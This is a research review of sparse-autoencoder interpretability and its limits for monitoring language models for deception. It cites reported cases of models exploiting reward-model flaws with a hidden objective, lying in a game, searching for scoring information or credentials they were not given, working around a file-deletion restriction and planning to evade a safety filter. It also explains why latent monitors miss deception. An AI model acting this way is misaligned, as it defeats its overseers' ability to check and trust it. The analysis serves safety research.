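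Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six sparsity levels. They scored interpretability from automatic descriptions of latents, as Korznikov and colleagues did, and scored steering with AxBench. The rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

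Sparsity may partly explain even this modest relationship, since it could affect both scores. Among SAEs with similar L0, the correlation averaged 0.17, and its interval included zero. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, for the sparsest SAEs (L0 of about 50) and slightly negative at an L0 of 520 or more. The study compares averages for whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the more interpretable of two latents in the same SAE is better for steering.

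Wang and colleagues then chose latents by their effect on the language model's next-token probabilities. If $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$, they compute

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

before and after amplifying a latent, and prefer latents that change it most. This improved steering scores by 53% on average over the criterion of Arad and colleagues. Among the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero. Anyone who wants to steer a model should therefore choose latents by their measured effects. Those measurements would be equally valid for a random direction, which is why they don't need the dictionary model.

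### Why successful steering does not identify the network's units

Let $M(x)$ be some measure of the output, such as how much the network prefers one answer to another. For a small push of size $\alpha$ along an atom $\hat d$,

$$M(x + \alpha \hat d) - M(x) \approx \alpha\, \nabla M(x) \cdot \hat d .$$

Suppose that $M$ responds only to movement along one direction $u$. An atom 60° away from $u$ has half the effect of $u$, and doubling the strength $\alpha$ makes up the difference. Steering experiments usually adjust the strength. Wang and colleagues tried six strengths for each latent and used half of the prompts to pick the best. An atom can therefore score highly even if it points well away from the direction the network uses. The part of the push perpendicular to $u$ may have side effects, but a test detects them only if it measures the right things. This also helps explain why dictionaries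 with partly random atoms did so well in Korznikov and colleagues' editing tests.

Steering can also give an activation a value that no ordinary text would produce. The effect is then real, but it is weak evidence of how the network works without steering.

Switching off an active latent gives better evidence, because it removes something that was present on an ordinary input. The effect is approximately

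$$-\hat z_i\, \nabla M(x) \cdot \hat d_i ,$$

so a latent that never fires has no effect. But the atom still gets credit for any overlap with the direction the network uses. If an atom mixes French and contracts, switching off its latent may change the language of the output through only the French part. A second intervention can help to separate the parts, as in the spelling experiment by Chanin and colleagues, where removing the "starts with S" direction from an atom eliminated its effect.

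Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that the latents a good detector appears to rely on can differ from those that affect the network's answers. They instructed the chat version of Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and they took a linear probe for truth from earlier work. If the probe's weights are $w$, latent $i$ contributes about

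$$\hat z_i\,(w \cdot \hat d_i)$$

to its output. They ranked the latents by the size of $w \cdot \hat d_i$, which ignores how active they are, and separately by how sensitive the network's preference for "True" over "False" was to each latent. The top 100 latents in the two rankings had 12 in common. Chance would give fewer than one, but most of the probe's top latents were still not among those to which the answer was most sensitive.

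Switching off 16 latents that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 latents that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. The researchers chose the first group for its influence on the answer, which explains part of this difference. On held-out statements, the gap between the first two groups was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%.

In another comparison, Tiwari and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting latents without using the network's answers. They chose 16 by how much each contributed to the probe's output, which depends partly on how strongly it fired. Switching these off changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 latents whose atoms best aligned with the probe. A latent can align well with the probe even if it rarely fires on these questions.

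Even the effective latents may not represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, switching off shared latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" but only four the other way, and the answers became no more accurate. Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as removing evidence for "True". But the effect would be the same if the latents encoded a general tendency to answer "True" whatever the statement, so the test can't distinguish the two interpretations.

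### Discovering hypotheses

Peng, Movva and colleagues, some of whom later wrote *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that SAEs are poor tools for acting on known concepts but powerful ones for discovering unknown concepts. In the detection and steering tests where other methods beat SAEs, researchers specified the concept in advance. Many other methods can detect or produce a concept that has already been named, but few of them can list candidate concepts that nobody has thought of.

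Their main example is hypothesis generation. Movva and colleagues trained SAEs on embeddings of news headlines and congressional speeches to find out which concepts predict a headline's popularity or a speaker's party. The SAEs learned latents for concepts including protests, "how to" questions and criticism of Congress for inaction. Suppose the latent for protests is more active on popular headlines. A researcher can state the hypothesis in words, ask people or a language model to mark which new headlines mention protests, and check whether those headlines are more popular. This test doesn't use the SAE, so even if the latent was a mixture of protests and police, the researcher will find out whether the hypothesis fails or is weaker than expected.

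The new headlines matter because an SAE produces thousands of candidates, some of which will fit the original data by chance. Testing 20 hypotheses on fresh data, each at a significance level of 0.25% instead of 5%, keeps the probability of any false discovery below 5%.

The other example in their paper is work by Lindsey and colleagues on what a language model represents while it adds numbers or writes a poem. This is also discovery, but a hypothesis about the inside of a network is harder to test independently than one about headlines. Nobody can label the network's intermediate steps by reading them, so the researcher has to intervene, which brings back the problem of mixed atoms. Whether a concept was already known therefore matters less than whether the hypothesis can be tested without the dictionary it came from.

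Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in the reward models that score a model's answers during training, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams discovered the hidden objective, using techniques that included SAEs, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. Because the organisers knew the right answer, they could judge the teams' conclusions without trusting any SAE.

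The experiment is better evidence that audits can succeed than that they need SAEs. Marks later noted that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was a good baseline for the same task. Latents also turned out to have less of an advantage for checking datasets than it first appeared. Kantamneni and colleagues used a punctuation latent to discover that AI-written texts in one dataset were more likely to end with a full stop, while human ones often ended with a space. They could have found this by looking at the tokens on which an ordinary logistic regression was most active.

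In one case, a latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on mislabelled sentences. The latent, which detects ungrammatical text, didn't match many of the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A majority vote of three language models marked about 25% of a sample of the labels as wrong. The logistic regression was trained on the original labels, but an SAE learns without labels, so wrong labels can't affect its latents. Logistic regression still flagged many of the same errors, and the two methods had about the same accuracy overall.

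### How Anthropic uses latents

System cards, the reports developers publish about their models' capabilities and risks, show how a laboratory uses these methods. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE latents among its practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. The company's April card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a larger system that used latents to monitor training.

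Anthropic first compared matched pairs of texts to find latents for concepts such as deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and awareness of being tested. It then sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude models sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups. Anthropic didn't use the latents' activity as a training signal.

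The later steps are essential because the thresholds together flag many ordinary transcripts. If each latent's threshold flags 1% of them, and 50 latents fire independently, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. But the results don't depend on what the latents represent. In one transcript flagged by a "strategic manipulation" latent, the model searched the filesystem for information about how its work would be scored, and found it. Anyone can confirm this by reading the transcript, even if the latent represents something else.

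Anthropic also draws conclusions that depend on a latent's meaning. In another episode, the model had to delete some files but lacked the tool, so it emptied them instead. A latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered this. The card concludes that the model represented its action as morally wrong, and warns that training on such episodes could teach it to ignore restrictions. But the latent might respond to workarounds in general, or to any mention of an unmet requirement. Repeating the episode with explicit permission to empty the files would help test this. If the latent fired just as strongly, it would probably not be a sign of guilt.

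Anthropic is more careful elsewhere in the card. When the model planned a way around a safety filter, latents for secrecy and policy violations fired. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was circumventing a check, but not that it considered doing so wrong. Anthropic also compared latents with the output of an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe activations in words. Agreement between the two is useful, but it isn't independent confirmation because both depend on the same activations. Anthropic also warns that the verbalizer can invent details.

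The card's steering experiments show that a latent's label is a poor guide to its effects. In one transcript, the model searched for login credentials it hadn't been given. Steering against a latent for "unsafe and risky code" made the model do the task by ordinary means. Steering towards the latent also reduced the searching, because the model more often stopped and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering increased bad behaviour and stronger steering reduced it.

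Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and disapproval of it, and cites as support that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the atom all represent negative, agitated emotions. But the highest cosine similarity was 0.13, so each vector accounts for less than 2% of the atom's squared length. The measured effects are much more certain than this explanation, but they may not last, because the effects of individual latents often changed during later stages of training.

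The card relies mainly on other tools to measure whether the model knew it was being tested. It used the verbalizer and a vector made by subtracting the average activations on ordinary prompts from the average on prompts that mention a test. In simulated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed some awareness of being tested, usually without the model mentioning it. In records of internal use, the figure was about 0.3%. The two methods agreed only weakly, so these percentages depend heavily on the choice of method.

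Anthropic then suppressed three vectors related to tests and monitoring, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with misuse. The increase was measured, but it is less clear whether it means that the model behaves better because it believes it is being tested. The Opus 4.6 card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in a review, reports a similar result and offers another explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, it would be just as suspicious and cautious with real users.

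### Which claims need the dictionary model

The table sorts the kinds of claim in this section by what has to be true for them to hold.

| Claim | What has to be true | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| A latent detects French in a company's messages | The test messages resemble those in use | Labelled messages that played no part in choosing the latent |
| Pushing along an atom reduces credential hunting | The prompts and the strength of the push resemble those in use | Runs with and without the push |
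| Headlines about protests are more popular | The pattern holds beyond the data that suggested it | New headlines, labelled without the SAE |
| A flagged transcript contains cheating | The reviewer judges it correctly | Reading the transcript |
| The network uses an atom's direction to answer | The effect comes from that direction, not from something mixed into the atom | Switching off the latent, with controls for the other parts |
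| A model regards its own action as wrong | The latent responds to wrongdoing, not to something that accompanies it | Contrasting cases, which can rule out only the alternatives someone thinks of |
| A latent is one of the network's own concepts | Activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, the data determine those directions, and training found them | No direct check in a real network |

The last claim can't be checked directly because nobody can observe the true features of a real network. A researcher can compare a latent with human labels, the network's behaviour or latents from another SAE, but a merged atom, such as the earlier one for French contracts, can do well in all three comparisons. To conclude from this that the network has a single concept of French contracts, the researcher must assume that a correct dictionary would have separated two concepts if there had been two.

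Marks endorsed another participant's description of SAEs as closer to clustering algorithms than to a way to find the "true representational directions" of a network. Sorting customers into five clusters can help a shop plan its advertising even if the customers don't really fall into five types. On this view, SAEs can be useful even if the last claim in the table is false. According to the same discussion, many people had hoped SAEs would produce a complete and accurate list of a network's concepts, which would let them verify its safety. That plan does require the dictionary model to be correct.

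Other uses fall in between, because they don't assume the whole model but lack data for a direct check. Marks estimates that only about 35% of the value of interpretability comes from finding unexpected problems, and thinks more comes from overseeing a network's reasoning when no available data isolate the part that matters. For example, a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies may rely partly on gender. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues removed latents from such a classifier that people judged to be about gender, without needing examples that separated gender from profession.

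For that classifier, researchers had balanced data to confirm that the method worked. They later found that deleting gendered words also did well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. In a real application without such data, nobody could measure whether the removal had succeeded, and the user would have to trust that the latents labelled "gender" contained most of the classifier's information about gender and little else. The same problem arises in another of Marks's examples, separating what a language model believes from what it expects its user to believe. If the two always agree in the available data, no test score can show which of them a latent represents.

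## Can a dictionary show that something is absent, or be relied on with new data?

Suppose a company monitors its language model with a latent labelled "deception", and the latent does not activate for a month. Unlike the checkable claims in the last section, the conclusion that the model deceived nobody depends on what the dictionary leaves out.

### Why a deception latent can stay silent

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) placed language models in a game where lying was the easiest way to win. The model was the secret leader of one faction, and the other players demanded to know which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers examined Gemma Scope latents with automatic labels such as "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech", and found that most were inactive during most of the lies. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception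 latents up or down didn't stop the lying, although the same method applied to a banana latent stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

These results are preliminary, with 2 to 30 trials per model. The simplest explanation is that the labels were misleading, since a latent that fires on news stories about fraud may not fire when the model itself is lying.

Choosing latents by comparing their activity across conditions works better. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) picked the two latents in each layer whose activity differed most between truthful and deceptive instructions, and some fired almost exclusively under one kind of instruction. But these latents may respond to the instruction to lie, and if so, they could stay inactive when a model deceives without being told to.

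Even a latent with an accurate label can miss cases because another latent has absorbed them. For example, if an insurance fraud latent absorbs fraud cases from a general deception latent, the general latent will not activate on a fraudulent claim.

A feature may also be too rare in the training text to get its own latent. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model that refuses harmful requests. One SAE was trained on web text and the other on chatbot conversations. The researchers computed the model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and tried to rebuild it from a few atoms of each dictionary. One atom from the chat SAE rebuilt it better than 32 from the web SAE. Removing that atom's direction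 from the activations also made the model stop refusing, slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself.

Someone who had only the web SAE might have concluded that the model had no specific representation of refusal. The usual scores would have done little to reveal the mistake, since the web SAE explained 75% of the variance on chat data and the chat SAE explained 81%. Kissane and colleagues suggest that web text contains plenty of harmful material but few harmful requests, so a latent for such requests would have improved the web SAE too little for training to produce one. They tested only one small model, with one SAE per dataset.

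Much larger dictionaries have gaps too. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but only about 60% of them had latents in its dictionary of 34 million.

### What can stay in the residual

A missing feature can remain in the residual even if training reaches a minimum of the loss. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a condition for this. Let $u$ be the missing feature's direction, and let $s$ be its strength minus its average, with variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose that $s$ is uncorrelated with the rest of the residual, and let $\theta_i$ be the angle between $u$ and atom $i$. At a local minimum of the L1 loss, every latent satisfies

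$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\min_{\hat z_i = 0} s \;\le\; -\sigma^2\cos\theta_i \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\max_{\hat z_i = 0} s ,$$

where the minimum and maximum are over the inputs on which latent $i$ is silent.

Each inequality rules out a small change that would lower the loss. Suppose we add $\varepsilon s$ to the activity of latent $i$, so that it represents a little of the missing feature. The squared error falls by about $2\varepsilon\sigma^2\cos\theta_i$. But $s$ may be negative on inputs where the latent was inactive, and the latent's activity can't be negative. We must therefore also raise its activity by $-\varepsilon\min s$ on every input and adjust the offset to compensate. This adds $-\lambda\varepsilon\min s$ to the penalty. The left-hand inequality holds when this increase is at least as large as the decrease in squared error. Subtracting $\varepsilon s$ instead gives the right-hand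 inequality.

If the atom is perpendicular to $u$, the middle term is zero, and the condition holds as long as the missing feature is sometimes above and sometimes below its average while the latent is inactive. A dictionary can therefore omit a feature that varies widely while each latent is inactive.

For example, suppose a deception feature has strength 1 on one input in 10,000 and sometimes occurs without latent $i$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the condition holds if the cosine similarity between atom $i$ and the deception direction is at most about 0.1. In 4,096 dimensions, 65,536 random atoms would almost certainly all have similarities below that limit. The feature could therefore have no latent even if it is as strong as any other when it appears.

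The condition covers only changes to latents already in use. A spare latent could lower the loss by representing any residual longer than $\lambda/2$, so the problem arises when every latent already represents something more useful to the reconstruction. Real residuals contain useful structure, since Engels and colleagues found that restoring it improved the language model's predictions.

The result is different if the missing feature occurs only when some latent fires. Suppose all the deception in the training text happens during negotiations, and a negotiation latent fires on every negotiation. Whenever that latent doesn't fire, $s$ has the same slightly negative value, and an atom perpendicular to $u$ fails the condition. Training then mixes some of the deception direction into the negotiation atom. In Dorrell's example, part of a missing "labrador" feature ends up in the "dog" atom. The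 negotiation latent would still be a poor detector of deception, because it also fires during honest negotiations.

### How much silence is worth

Let $\pi$ be the prior probability that an episode involves deception, and let $c$ be the latent's catch rate, the share of deceptive episodes on which it fires. If the latent never fires on honest episodes, the probability of deception given silence is

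$$\frac{\pi(1-c)}{1-\pi c}.$$

With a prior of 1% and a catch rate of 60%, the probability that a silent episode is deceptive is $0.004/0.994$, or about 0.4%, which is roughly 4,000 in every million silent episodes. If the catch rate is unknown, the probability could be anywhere from zero to the original 1%, so silence may not reduce it at all.

A latent's failure to activate over many messages can also be weaker evidence of honesty than it seems. Suppose a model is deceptive in either all of ten messages or none of them, and the latent activates on none. If the latent has an independent 60% chance of detecting each deceptive message, the probability of deception falls from 1% to about one in a million. But a 60% detection rate could also mean that the latent always detects some kinds of deception and never detects others. If all ten messages involve the same kind, the probability falls only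 to 0.4%, and adding more messages of that kind doesn't lower it further. Absorption tends to cause this second pattern, because the same more specific latent activates in place of the general one each time.

### What would support a claim of absence

The most direct support for treating a latent's silence as evidence against deception is a catch rate measured on episodes that researchers know to be deceptive. If the latent fires on all of 30 such episodes, the catch rate is at least 90% with 95% confidence, and silence lowers a 1% prior probability of deception to at most about 0.1%. Lowering it to 0.01% would take about 300 such episodes without a miss.

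These figures depend on the test cases being a fair sample of the deception that might occur. Researchers can produce cases by instructing or training a model to deceive, but a model that starts to deceive for other reasons may do so in ways the latent doesn't detect. It therefore helps to test many kinds of deception and report the detection rate for each, since an average can hide a kind that the latent always misses.

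It also helps to use more than one latent. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, latents together detected deception about as well as the activations did, so a classifier that uses many latents may catch what one misses. In another experiment by DeLeeuw and colleagues, the overall pattern of latent activity differed between prompts where a model carried out insider trades and prompts where it refused. But the latents that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Quantity fields in structured data", which suggests they responded to the wording of the prompts. With 149 prompts and about 65,000 latents, some latents would also separate the two groups by chance.

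Another advantage of a linear probe on the activations is that it can use information in the residual. Researchers can also measure how much of a deception direction the SAE fails to reconstruct, as Kissane and colleagues did for refusal, but only if they already know that direction.

Another test is to replace the activations with the SAE's reconstructions while the model is deceiving. If the deception stops, but random errors as large as the reconstruction error don't stop it, the residual probably contains something the deception depends on. Finding no active deception features anywhere in the dictionary would then be weak evidence of honesty.

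These tests support claims about particular kinds of deception on particular kinds of input. Showing that a model has no representation of deception at all would require a complete dictionary, and no test described here can establish that a dictionary is complete.

### What new text does to a dictionary

A catch rate measured on one kind of text may not hold on another, because the best-fitting dictionary depends on the distribution of activations. Dorrell used the condition on pairs of latents to test whether a dictionary still fits the data. The GPT-2 SAE described earlier had no violations among about 3,700 latents on web text like its training data. It also had none on English Wikipedia, but it had some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code.

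The violating pairs were hierarchies that the training data didn't contain. For example, one latent fires on foreign words such as "résumé" in English text, but in French text it fires so often that a latent for words like "as" and "like" fires only when the foreign-word latent does. On the original web text, the foreign-word latent was silent almost every time grammatical latents of this kind fired, in one case 2,115 of 2,129 times.

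One latent fires on islands and beaches in web text, but in Python code it fires inside nested indentation. A monitor that relied on its label would report beaches in source code, so new kinds of text can cause false alarms as well as missed detections.

The residual condition gives a second test. Dorrell calculated the smallest penalty at which the residual would satisfy the condition and divided it by the penalty used in training. A ratio above 1 means the condition is violated. The ratio was between 0.19 and 0.35 on web text and on Wikipedia in all three languages, but between 1.0 and 1.9 on code. French passed this test, although it had failed the pairwise one.

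Neither test needs labelled data, so both are easy to run. A failure is a useful warning, but a pass is weak evidence that the dictionary fits. When Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers of GPT-2, the unexplained variance rose from 14% to 30% in the layer before and 25% in the layer after, yet no pair violated the condition. Two layers later, the SAE did worse than predicting the average activation, yet only three pairs violated the condition.

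*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports two other warning signs. Inputs unlike the training data tend to activate more latents, and they often have a larger reconstruction error. In GPT-2, latents started to fire spuriously as the share of misspelt words increased. The first sign doesn't work for a TopK SAE, because it activates the same number of latents on every input.

Context length can matter as well as content. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) cites a finding by Anders and Bloom that latents trained on contexts of one length don't generalise to longer ones. A latent that works at the start of a conversation might therefore fail near the end.

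### Whether detectors carry over

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested how well SAE latents detect answerability, meaning whether a model has enough information to answer a question. They used 2,000 questions about short passages to pick the best latents from the 131,000 in an SAE for the chat version of Gemma 2. On other questions from the same dataset, these latents were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%.

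Both the latents and the probe gave erratic results on other datasets. Several latents and the probe did well at classifying equations as solvable or not. The latents did badly on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and the probe did badly on questions about celebrities. Combining latents improved accuracy on the original dataset, but on the others the combination was no better than the best single latent.

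The dictionary contained good latents for the equations, the yes-or-no questions and the celebrities, but the search on the original dataset had found different ones. This is another reason not to conclude too much from a latent's failure to activate, since it may be the wrong latent for the new data. The study covers only one concept in one family of models, though a monitor for deception would face the same difficulty.

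In DeepMind's experiments on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues also found that SAE detectors lost more accuracy on new data than linear probes did. But probes can also fail on new combinations of familiar features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with synthetic data. In their simplest example, the training data contain features 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. A detector for feature 1 can score well in training by relying partly on feature 2, but it fails when feature 1 appears with feature 3.

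With up to 500 features, classical dictionary learning was 92% accurate on the new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. An optimiser with the true dictionary reached about 97%. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that nobody can yet run this test on ordinary text, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts. That is unfortunate for monitoring, since a dangerous situation may well be a new combination, such as a routine customer-service task in which the model comes across an administrator's password.

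When data from the new domain are available, training on them helps. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on clinical text with the general Gemma Scope SAEs. The clinical SAEs left smaller residuals, and a linear function of the activation could predict less of those residuals, which suggests that the clinical SAEs had captured more of the features specific to medicine. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) keeps the original SAE unchanged and trains a second one on its residual in the new domain, which avoids damaging the latents that already work. Both approaches require text from the new domain, so they can't prepare a dictionary for situations nobody has anticipated.

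### Monitoring a model after further training

Further training changes the network as well as the text it processes. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models (trained only to predict text) and applied them to those models' chat versions. Switching from web text to conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. Kissane and colleagues similarly found that how well an SAE reconstructed the refusal direction depended more on the text it was trained on than on whether it was trained on the base or chat model.

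Reconstruction became only modestly worse, but the set of active latents changed more. Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens on which the base and chat activations clearly differed, about 13% to 17% of the total. On these tokens, the latents active in both models made up only 10% to 50% of those active in either.

They then studied refusal in Gemma-2-2B. For each version of the model, base and chat, they chose the 64 latents whose activity increased most on harmful requests. Only five latents were in both sets. Removing a direction built from the chat model's set reduced the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's set reduced it only to about 70%. Some of this difference may come from the prompt format, because they read the base model's activations at a line break and the chat model's at the end of its chat template. Even so, someone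 who had chosen the latents before chat training would have missed most of the useful ones.

The same experiment is evidence that a dictionary can remain useful after the model is trained further. The SAE was trained only on the base model's activations on web text, yet it contained atoms that could control refusal in the chat model. The match was partial, since 64 of these atoms together reached a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the refusal direction. Further training mostly changed when the latents fired.

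Peng and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on different text share many atoms. Much of the remaining disagreement could come from the training process rather than the text, since Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs differ considerably even when trained on the same data.

This is reassuring mainly for features that are common in both datasets, because the theory of Peng and colleagues guarantees agreement only on those. A feature for an unusual kind of deception may be rare in every available dataset, in which case the guarantee wouldn't cover it. Even if an atom is shared, its latent may not fire on the right inputs after the network has changed.

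After each stage of further training, developers therefore need to choose their latents and measure the catch rates again. This is easy for refusal, because they can send the new model harmful requests and see which latents activate. It is much harder for deception that occurs only in rare situations, or only when the model doesn't treat the situation as a possible test. Developers may have no confirmed examples from the new model, and an old catch rate of 60% might now be 20% or zero. At 20%, finding that the latents didn't activate would lower a 1% prior probability of deception only to 0.8%.
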